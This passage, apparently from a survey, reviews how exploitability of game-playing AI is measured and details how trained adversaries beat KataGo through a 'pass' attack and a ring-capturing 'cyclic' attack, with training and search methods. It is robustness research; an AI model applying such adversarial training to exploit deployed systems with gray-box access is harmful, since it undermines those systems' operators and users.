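KataGo's training differs from fictitious play in several ways that matter for the proof. The program plays against its current or a recent version, so it may lose the ability to beat an older style. It adjusts its network slightly towards the moves its search favoured in recent games, rather than computing a best response. If the search never tries a winning attack, the network does not learn to defend against it. The proof is also about the average of all the strategies, whereas people download a single network.

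Self-play can still work well without these assumptions if the game is transitive enough. In a fully transitive game, A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, so a program that keeps beating its latest version also keeps getting better against everyone else. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as a mixture of transitive and cyclic parts, and notes that self-play performs poorly when the transitive part is weak. For Go, the question is how strong the cyclic part is at KataGo's level.

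*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that few strategies should beat each other in cycles near perfect play. It pictures all the strategies in a game as a spinning top. A strategy's height is its general strength, and the top's width at that height shows how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is very wide in the middle because mediocre players can have many different styles, each good against some and bad against others. It narrows again near perfect play because a very strong player makes few mistakes that a particular style could exploit.

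"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. On a 19 by 19 board, each player can begin by placing stones on its own half, where they do not interfere with the opponent's. The order of these moves can encode about 1,000 bits, enough for each player to announce its strategy. Both players then look up in a prearranged table which strategy should win, and the player who should lose resigns. A suitable table produces the cycle. These strategies play terribly because they lose on purpose, so the proof does not show that such cycles exist among players who are trying to win.

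The spinning-top shape would explain why simple self-play is enough to produce a strong program. In the simplest version of the model, strategies form layers, and every strategy beats all those in lower layers. A program that trains against all the strategies in one layer and learns to beat them all must have moved to a higher layer. This takes a huge population of opponents in a wide layer, but a few may be enough near the top. A program that searches ahead and has a suitable network starts fairly high up, so it could avoid most of the cycles.

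To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players for each of several board games by varying how far standard search programs looked ahead and changing their random choices. They grouped the players by finding an equilibrium, removing the players in it and repeating the process with the rest. The groups were largest at medium strength and smaller at both ends, as the model predicts. In a simple training simulation, small populations of opponents cycled, while populations above a certain size usually reached the strongest strategies.

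Results from human players also seemed to fit. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games between strong chess players on the website Lichess. When they used only pairs who had met more than 80 times, their method found no cyclic component in its main fit. The video game StarCraft II looked less transitive.

This evidence is weaker for KataGo than it may appear. Czarnecki and colleagues' Go players used boards of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 points, where a search a few moves deep already covers much of the game. The strongest of them could therefore be close to perfect, and perfect players cannot form a cycle because no one beats them. On the full board, nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play. None of the search programs or chess players in these samples had trained specifically to beat one opponent, so the samples could show at most that cycles are rare among strong players who aim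 to play well in general.

Wang and colleagues present their adversary as a direct challenge to the argument. The adversary beats KataGo, amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats amateurs. In the layered version of the model, a player cannot be in a lower layer than anyone it beats, so KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs must all be in the same layer. KataGo's layer therefore cannot be a narrow one near the top.

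Czarnecki and colleagues can reply that real games do not divide into such neat layers. Their more general model only requires that a higher group does at least as well as a lower one when each group chooses its best mixture of players. A single cycle does not refute a claim about how common cycles are at different levels, and cycles may still become rarer somewhere above KataGo's level. But a worst-case score depends on a single opponent, so even if cycles become much rarer as players improve, a program can lose nearly all its games to the one weak player that exploits it.

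Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that a learning algorithm that only has to beat certain opponents may find strategies that beat them but are otherwise very weak. They mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. They therefore expect cycles to cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people, who would rarely choose to play such strategies.

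## Measuring the worst case: best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy that beats one player and loses to most others is not unusual. The best response to a fixed strategy is whatever scores highest against it, even if it loses to everyone else.

Let u(r, s) be the average payoff to strategy r against strategy s, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. The players alternate sides, so neither benefits from moving first. The best response to s is

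b(s) = argmax u(r, s), over all strategies r

and the exploitability of s is

ε(s) = u(b(s), s) − v

where v is the most that any opponent can average against perfect play. With alternating sides, v is zero in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the exploitability is simply what the best response wins.

A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows how much each reply gains or loses against each move.

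| Reply | From rock (50%) | From paper (25%) | From scissors (25%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A mixture of replies cannot do better, because its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs in the three rows.

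An evaluator could easily miss this weakness. Against a pool with equal numbers of opponents who always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors, the player averages zero, as does an unexploitable player who chooses each move a third of the time. The best response, always playing paper, is more exploitable than the player it beats. It loses every game to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that player's.

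On this scale, an adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. An opponent with unlimited computing power would probably average close to 1 against almost any Go program, so exact exploitability would be of little use for judging which program is safer.

### Why a found opponent gives only a lower bound

Whatever opponent r an evaluator finds, it cannot win more than the best response:

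u(r, s) ≤ u(b(s), s)

Suppose the evaluator tests the rock-paper-scissors player against an opponent who plays rock and paper equally often. This opponent averages 0.125 per game, so the player's exploitability is at least 0.125. An opponent who always plays scissors loses 0.25 per game, which adds no information because exploitability is never below zero. Neither test rules out an exploitability of 0.25 or more. To establish an upper bound, the evaluator has to consider every possible reply, which takes three rows of a table here but is infeasible in Go.

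A strong opponent therefore proves that a program is weak, within the margin of error for the number of games played. If the search finds only a weak opponent, it may have missed a stronger one. The bounds also don't rank programs. If one opponent wins 0.4 per game against program A and another wins 0.2 per game against program B, B could still be more exploitable.

### Exact values in limit poker

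Poker researchers were among the first to measure the worst case in a large game. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards appear on the table, and the size of every bet is fixed. Visiting each of the game's roughly 9 × 10^17 states once would take ten years at three billion per second, so researchers had previously compared programs mainly in tournaments.

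Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced the calculation to about a day. The standard method goes through the game separately for each combination of private cards. They instead followed only the shared cards and the bets, which both players can see, and handled all 1,326 possible private hands together at each point. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. They also found a quicker way to compare hands at the end of a game, treated situations that differ only in the names of the suits as one, and split the work into 24,570 independent pieces and ran them on 72 processors. None of these steps is an approximation, so the results are exact apart from rounding.

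Wins and losses are measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, or 750 on average. Professionals aim to win at least 50. Johanson and colleagues measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, including two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program.

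| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, although it narrowly beat both. PULPO was one of the most exploitable programs, yet it won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against all opponents. Its designers were not trying to approximate an equilibrium, so it was reasonable for them to accept high exploitability in exchange for higher winnings.

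Most of these programs had trained on a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues tracked two strategies during this kind of training. The strategies' exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, even as it kept falling in the simplified game. The researchers compare this to overfitting, in which a program keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data.

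Computing an exact best response requires knowing the program's complete strategy in advance. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without this knowledge would be unlikely to win the full 135 from the least exploitable program.

### A simple opponent for no-limit poker

In the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, which raises the number of decision points from about 10^14 to more than 10^160 and makes an exact best response infeasible to compute. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, replaced it with a simple opponent they called local best response.

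This opponent has access to the tested program's strategy. At the start of a hand it considers every possible pair of private cards equally likely, and after each action it updates the probabilities according to how often the program would act that way with each pair. It then calculates the expected gain from each available bet, assuming that the program either folds immediately or that nobody bets again. For a bet of a chips when there is no earlier bet to match, the gain is

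f × pot + (1 − f) × (w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a)

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the probability of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, the bet is 10, f is 40% and w is 45%. The expected gain is 4 + 0.6 × (9 − 5.5) = 6.1 chips. If checking (passing without a bet) would win the pot 55% of the time, it is worth 5.5 chips, so the opponent bets.

Lisý and Bowling played local best response against two older versions of Hyperborean and against Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 competition. In every match between that competition's top three programs, the winner gained less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Local best response won at least 3.18 big blinds per hand from each of its four opponents, even after allowing for the margin of error, which is more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

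The bound depended heavily on which actions the opponent was allowed to take. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, the opponent won 619 per hand from the 2013 Hyperborean. When it could only check or call in the first two rounds, it won 5,062 per hand. Its calculation ignores later betting, so it tended to bet too early, before it had learned much about the program's cards.

In another test, local best response played a program that distinguished every hand but had learned only a few bet sizes. When local best response could use only those sizes, it lost 536 per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a best response under the same restriction could win 90. When it could use other sizes, it won 2,403. The evaluators could have wrongly concluded from the first result that the program had no weakness, because they had not allowed local best response to make the bets that exposed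 it.

### Adversaries for simulated robots

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker. A more general approach trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Because the victim never changes, it becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary then faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, whose optimal solution is a best response.

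*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to four two-player contests between simulated robots: a runner trying to get past a blocker, a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling between humanoids, and sumo wrestling between four-legged "ants". Another team had already trained the victims by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could observe a victim's actions but had no access to its network.

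The runner's adversary never learned to block. Instead, it fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. In the penalty shoot-out, the adversary didn't stand up either. In humanoid sumo, where falling means losing, it knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than a normal opponent did.

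Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse the victims, using one opponent that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner, so strangeness alone was not enough there. In the penalty shoot-out they won 30% to 50%, so strangeness is harder to rule out as an explanation.

In a second test of how the adversary affected the runner, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, as expected against a runner that could not see it. Against the adversary, however, the blinded runner won 99% of games, because the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw.

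The adversaries did poorly in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an ant's joints give the adversary fewer ways to influence what the victim sees (15 position values, compared with a humanoid's 24). The two bodies also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

When the researchers trained the runner further against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra training had apparently removed one weakness and left another. A runner trained only against the adversary also lost its skill against a normal blocker. Training against a mixture of both opponents reduced this problem, but the normal blocker still won 57% of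 games, more than before the extra training.

The experiment showed that self-play can leave weaknesses that are easy to find. But its victims were far from superhuman, and a simulated body can lose the game through a small error in balance. The experiment left open whether a very strong program that searches ahead would also have such weaknesses.

### A learned best response to AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, addressed that question by combining a learned opponent with tree search. Their method resembles AlphaZero's training, except that one player is the frozen victim. It works as follows:

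1. The new opponent starts with an untrained network that has a policy head and a value head.
2. Before each of its moves, it searches from the current position. In a game with hidden cards, it first draws the victim's cards with the probabilities that follow from the victim's strategy and its earlier actions. In Go it can skip this step.
3. At its own turns in the search, it follows AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves. At the victim's turns, it uses the victim's policy to choose the reply.
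4. When the search ends, it picks its move as AlphaZero does, and the victim replies with its normal play.
5. After the game, the opponent's network learns from the result and from its own searches.

If the search predicts the victim's replies badly, the opponent will be weaker, but its results still give a valid lower bound on exploitability because they come from games against the real victim. In Go, this let Timbers and colleagues save computation by predicting replies with AlphaZero's policy head alone, although the actual victim ran 800 rounds of search before each move.

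Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they knew the right answer. Against opponents that moved at random, it achieved at least 95% of the best possible result in most games. They also trained it against two strategies for a toy version of poker, one that folded every hand and one that was a rough approximation of an equilibrium. Their exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the second was harder for the method to exploit. How quickly a learned opponent improves can therefore distinguish two programs with nearly the same worst case.

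The new method won 1.259 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling's much simpler opponent, using a few bet sizes and waiting until the last two rounds to bet, had won 4.020 per hand against the original. A more general method, even with far more computing, does not necessarily find a better opponent than one built with knowledge of the game.

For Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero, one with the original design and one with a different target for its value head. The original design won 23% of the games between them, which puts it 207 Elo points behind. But the learned opponent won about 20% of its games against the original design and about 40% against the other version. An evaluator who looked only at the games between the two versions would have preferred the one that lost more often to the learned opponent.

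That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because neither figure was close to the worst case. Timbers and colleagues later trained the opponent in stages, first against AlphaZero with a single round of search per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report that this raised the opponent's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same paper's graph as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 visits. On either reading, the opponent won far more than before although AlphaZero's design hadn't changed, so the earlier figures mostly measured how well the opponent had learned.

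The victim's strength is also unclear. It was the copy of AlphaZero that Wang and colleagues had trouble rating, with numerical estimates ranging from about 300th in the world to just below the best human. They could not test it against KataGo because AlphaZero is proprietary.

Timbers and colleagues told Wang and colleagues that the copy matched the original AlphaZero in internal tests. But in its published match against AlphaGo Zero, the original had a minute per move, enough for about 960,000 visits. The copy had 800, or 1,200 times fewer. Wang and colleagues' comparison with Lee Sedol, by way of AlphaGo, has a similar problem, because Lee had hours on the clock and they had to extrapolate to a program that searches for one second. The experiment therefore found an opponent that beat a strong searching program, but it did not establish that the program was superhuman.

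### Best responses inside training

A learned best response can also serve as an opponent in later training. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes policy-space response oracles, a general procedure that keeps a growing pool of strategies for each player and a table of how they score against each other. In each round, the procedure uses the table to choose a mixture of the opposing strategies, trains an approximate best response to that mixture, and adds that response to the pool. It then plays the new pairings to fill in the table.

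Suppose a pool for rock-paper-scissors starts with only a player who always chooses rock. The best response is paper. In a pool of rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third, and no reply can gain anything against it.

Training against a mixture avoids the endless cycling caused by answering only the latest strategy, but the guarantee depends on how good the best responses are. If learning fails to find paper as the answer to rock in the first round, the pool still contains only rock and looks unexploitable. The table also takes a lot of computation to fill in, because 100 strategies on each side make 10,000 pairings. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is an example of continuing work to reduce the amount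 of training required.

*ApproxED* (2023) trains strategies to reduce an estimate of their own exploitability, which it calculates with learned best responses. In a set of games with continuous choices, it outperformed earlier methods, which tended to cycle or diverge. Like any measure that relies on a found opponent, the estimate can fall either because the strategy has become safer or because the learned responses no longer exploit its weaknesses.

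AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used dedicated opponents of this kind on a large scale. Its main agents trained against a league of other agents, including exploiters trained to find weaknesses. Some exploiters trained only against the main agents, so they did not have to become good all-round players. The games they won exposed weaknesses for the main agents to correct.

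DeepMind's main measurement of AlphaStar in 2019 was still a score against sampled opponents. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ranking, which reflects its results against the people it played there. An exploiter trained against the finished, frozen program would have tested the worst case. KataGo's self-play training included no exploiters, so Wang and colleagues had to train one separately.

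## The trained adversary that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues allowed their adversary only to place stones or pass, as in ordinary play. They also wanted it to lose to players whom KataGo beats, because its wins against KataGo must then come from exploiting a weakness in KataGo's play.

### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary had gray-box access to KataGo, without access to its weights. An attacker with the weights could copy them or use them to calculate what would mislead the network most. An attacker who can run a copy of a commercial program may have gray-box access even if the company keeps the weights secret.

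The adversary's network began with random weights because gray-box access ruled out starting from KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also expected a random start to encourage the search for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might just have become a better Go player. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels in KataGo's, and needed about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position.

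In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen KataGo, the victim, and learns only from its own turns. Self-play uses both sides' moves as training data, but learning from the victim's moves would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo. The training otherwise follows the AlphaZero pattern.

A randomly initialized network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns very little from the results. KataGo's extra outputs let the network learn something even from a lost game. The adversary also trained against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. The early victims were KataGo's published checkpoints, and the later ones were the final checkpoint with more search.

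Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary against six KataGo checkpoints that played without search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the adversary moved on to the next checkpoint whenever it won more than half its games. The curriculum for their second adversary had 28 stages. It began with a much earlier and smaller KataGo network, followed by ten later checkpoints without search. The last of these checkpoints then played with search, starting at 2 visits per move and doubling at each stage up to 131,072. Once the victim began to search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

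### Searching with a model of the victim

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent evaluates positions the way the searching program does and picks its own best reply. An adversary needs a different assumption, because a trap is an otherwise bad move that becomes excellent when the opponent doesn't see it.

Suppose a trap gives the adversary a 95% chance of winning if the victim ignores it and a 2% chance if the victim answers correctly, while a quiet move gives a 10% chance however the victim replies. Ordinary search finds the correct answer to the trap, so it values the trap at close to 2% and prefers the quiet move. But if the victim's policy head gives a 90% probability to ignoring the trap, the adversary's actual chance of winning with it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 86%.

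Like Timbers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues therefore used the victim's own network to predict its replies. At the victim's turns, the search samples a reply from the probabilities given by the victim's policy head. At the adversary's turns, it applies KataGo's usual rule, which scores each move by an upper confidence bound. This is an optimistic estimate that shrinks towards the move's average value as the search explores the move further. The averages and visit counts include only finished games and positions in which the adversary is to move.

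This sampling version models a victim without search almost exactly. It underestimates a victim that searches, because search may reveal a trap that the policy head misses. A recursive version runs a complete search for the victim at each of the victim's turns in the tree. If the simulated search has the same settings as the real one, the prediction is as accurate as possible, although the victim's choice is still partly random. But simulating a victim with 4,096 visits makes the adversary's search take thousands of times as much computation.

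How much the recursive version helped depended on the adversary's training. The first adversary, trained only against victims without search, won 15% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used the sampling version and 88% when it used the recursive one. The finished second adversary had trained against victims that searched heavily. For this adversary, the recursive version did no better than sampling at up to 128 victim visits, the most the researchers could feasibly test.

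Simulating the victim's search may still help when the victim searches much more deeply. Wang and colleagues looked at the nine games out of 50 that the second adversary lost to KataGo with a million visits. In five of them, the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Simulating 10 visits for the victim corrected the mistake in two of the five positions, and 100 visits corrected a third. The last one took 100,000. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, which is small compared with the victim's million.

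Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. Letting it look further ahead did not help and may have hurt. Wang and colleagues used 600 visits in their main tests.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It trained for about 92,000 games, using the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 processor. The researchers estimated that this was 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

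In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo could capture these stones but passes instead, and the adversary also passes, ending the game. Under a literal count, KataGo doesn't score the empty points in its large area because the adversary's stones are still there, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last stone, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average it predicted a win by 135 points, although KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's value head gave the adversary a 98.6% chance, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%, so a much smaller network of the same type can learn to judge these positions. According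 to the researchers, KataGo misjudged them because nothing similar had come up in self-play.

KataGo can stop the attack with a little search. Even when the adversary used the recursive version of its own search, its win rate fell from 88% when KataGo used 8 visits to 8% at 16, and at 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo. The adversary therefore beat a version of KataGo that played at roughly professional strength, well below superhuman level.

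The result also led to a dispute about the rules. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that players normally use a literal count only after both sides have captured all the dead stones. They argue that the adversary still loses to KataGo by any realistic judgement. A human player in KataGo's position might also pass, confident that both sides would agree which stones were dead.

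Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was configured to follow. Its network receives the rule set as part of its input. KataGo also has optional features for games against people, including one that encourages it to pass when the game looks nearly over. Some observers suspected that these features had caused the losses, but the researchers had switched them off.

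The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake, since it could have captured the stones and won. But KataGo had outplayed its opponent everywhere except in the final count, so the objection is right that these wins are poor evidence of a weakness in its understanding of Go.

Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing and repeated the training. Their patch lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, the area it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. The patch also forbids moves inside that territory, because filling it in could eventually destroy KataGo's position. The first adversary lost every game against the patched program, which confirms that it had been winning because KataGo passed too early.

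The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search and 461 with 2,048 visits, a deficit of about 30 Elo points. But the patch also introduced a new weakness. In a position called seki, whoever plays first in a shared area loses their stones there, so both sides should leave it alone. The patched KataGo can run out of other moves, and because it cannot pass, it plays there and loses its stones. Another adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint, learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one. A new adversary trained against the patched program therefore had to be tested against both versions.

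### The cyclic attack

The second adversary wins differently, by inducing KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing it. Wang and colleagues describe one game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary began a small, square group that looked dead by normal standards in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edges, leaving KataGo dominant in the centre.

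At move 74 the adversary began to use the apparently dead stones in an encirclement. KataGo's stones formed a closed ring around the small group, and over more than 100 moves the adversary gradually surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves and still won by a huge margin. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found one of these moves. KataGo played elsewhere, and after the adversary's next move the ring could no longer escape.

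The attack emerged gradually over 545 million training steps. At 220 million, the adversary was beating KataGo's final checkpoint, playing without search, by surrounding large groups and leaving many of its own stones one move from capture. KataGo would fail to detect that its large group was running out of liberties. Most of the targeted groups were not yet rings, and the attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. By then it had learned to set the trap several moves before the capture, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect it.

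The table gives the finished adversary's results with 600 visits per move. The last column gives the usual 95% interval for that number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
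| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary had trained only against patched victims but did at least as well against unpatched ones, so it was not relying on a weakness that the patch had created. The objection about scoring does not apply either, because the adversary captures the decisive stones before the game ends.

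The researchers' website *Adversarial policies in Go* shows ten games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, all decided by large margins. The adversary won eight, seven by more than 100 points and one by 47.5. It lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to prepare the capture, so it has almost nothing left when the capture fails.

Wang and colleagues also analysed ten games that the adversary lost to the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the ring. Some of these mistakes came from the sampling version's assumption that KataGo would not search and so would miss the danger. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, though often with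 moves that it might have played anyway to tidy up a winning game.

### How far more search helps KataGo

Ten million visits per move is far beyond normal use and about 125 times the search that ELF OpenGo used against top professionals. A single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. With this much search, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. This result may slightly exaggerate its weakness, because KataGo ran 1,024 parallel search threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, and more threads tend to make a program weaker for the same number of visits.

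With only 50 games at each setting, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. The fall from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large to be chance, but it does not prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. The sampling version's model of KataGo becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more, so the adversary may play worse. KataGo might also form fewer rings.

To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits against an earlier version of the adversary. In each, a strong human player identified the last position in which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits in those positions. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. More search therefore improves KataGo's judgement of these positions, although in a few it needed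 hundreds of times the original number of visits.

An adversary can also adapt to deeper search. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the earlier version with 25 wins by the finished one against KataGo at ten million visits. KataGo's last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture against the earlier version and 8.4 moves before it against the finished one, so KataGo had to see the danger about two moves sooner.

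The researchers then chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. Some of the adversary's traps are therefore beyond any search that a player could practically run, but a sample this small, taken only from games that KataGo lost, cannot show how often a billion visits would fail in general.

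### What the adversary cost

The cyclic adversary took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, where one GPU-day is a single V100 processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later put it at about 10%, because they used the same figure for the adversary but raised the estimate for KataGo from 15,881 to 21,681 GPU-days.

Nobody had recorded the full cost of KataGo's training, because much of it took place on volunteers' computers. Its earlier run on known hardware had cost 6,730 GPU-days and produced about 1.23 billion rows of training data. The attacked checkpoint had learned from 2.90 billion rows. Wang and colleagues assumed that every row cost as much as the average row in the earlier run:

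6,730 × 2.90 / 1.23 ≈ 15,881

The result uses the exact row counts. They presented this as a lower bound because the public run used larger networks and more search than the earlier run did on average.

Tseng and colleagues tried to account for both differences. They took the compute per row from the last 118.5 days of the earlier run, when its networks needed about as much compute as those in the public run. Those days produced 761 million rows in 5,451 GPU-days, or 7.16 GPU-days per million. They then added 25% for the public run's deeper search. The public run's 1,669 million rows therefore took 1,669 × 7.16 × 1.25, or about 14,950 GPU-days, and adding the original 6,730 gives 21,681. The 25% is a rough estimate, so the 10% is approximate too.

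The adversary achieved most of its success well before its training ended. The table shows its win rate against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits at three points in training, along with its cost at each point as a share of each estimate.

| Adversary's GPU-days | Share of 15,881 | Share of 21,681 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 10.3% | 95.7% |

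Nearly half the total computing went into the last stretch of training, which hardly changed the result at 4,096 visits but trained the adversary against deeper search. The adversary's training used at least a tenth as much computing as KataGo's but less than 2% as many games (about a million, compared with 57 million), because in the later games KataGo searched thousands of positions before every move.

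### Losing to amateurs

By the Elo formula, 973 wins and 27 losses put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo with 4,096 visits. In the earlier chain of comparisons, KataGo was rated 4,500 with only 512 playouts, so the adversary would be rated above 5,100. At that rating, it should beat the best human, rated 3,845, in more than 99.9% of games.

The adversary loses to beginners. A member of Wang's team, a novice at Go, won both games against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and also easily beat the pass adversary as both colours. The team then put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, a rank typical of novices.

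These games were a slightly unfair test because the adversary chose its moves by predicting that its human opponents would reply like KataGo without search, and those predictions were constantly wrong. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of each person would have helped much, because their adversaries also did poorly against KataGo checkpoints they had not been trained to beat. The pass adversary became so specialised in beating the final checkpoint that its win rate against the first one in its curriculum fell to about 22%.

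These losses complete a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can reproduce such a cycle. The losses also rule out the possibility that the adversary had become a stronger Go player than KataGo with a tenth of the training compute, which would have been a remarkable advance in training but not an attack.

### Is any strange opponent enough?

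KataGo might have lost to any opponent whose play was different enough from what it saw in training. Gleave and colleagues had tested this idea on simulated robots, using opponents that moved at random or stood still. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent in Go with four simple scripts. One played random legal moves. Another chose random points as close to the edge of the board as possible, and a third filled the edge in order and spiralled inwards. The last mirrored KataGo's moves across a diagonal. All four passed if KataGo had just passed and ending the game would give them the win.

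When the unpatched KataGo played without search, one of these scripts, the edge player, won 45% of its games as White. But the scripts' wins usually depended on White's komi, and they almost never won as Black. The pass adversary, by contrast, won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. An older KataGo checkpoint did far worse than the final one, losing every game without search to both the random player and the edge player.

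Strange play may therefore account for part of the pass attack's success, but it does not explain the cyclic attack's. None of the scripts did well once KataGo had at least 4 visits. Against the patched version, they won almost no games even when it played without search, apart from an occasional win by the mirror player. The cyclic adversary beat that version in every game without search and in 95.7% of games with 4,096 visits.

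### Altered positions instead of an opponent

Lan and colleagues looked for weaknesses in Go programs without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two meaningless stones, and checked whether the program then made a serious mistake. They used KataGo with 800 visits as the examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if the examiner's estimate of the winning chances was within 10 percentage points of its estimate after a pass. The tested program failed if its own estimate was then wrong by at least 50 points, or if it chose a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 points.

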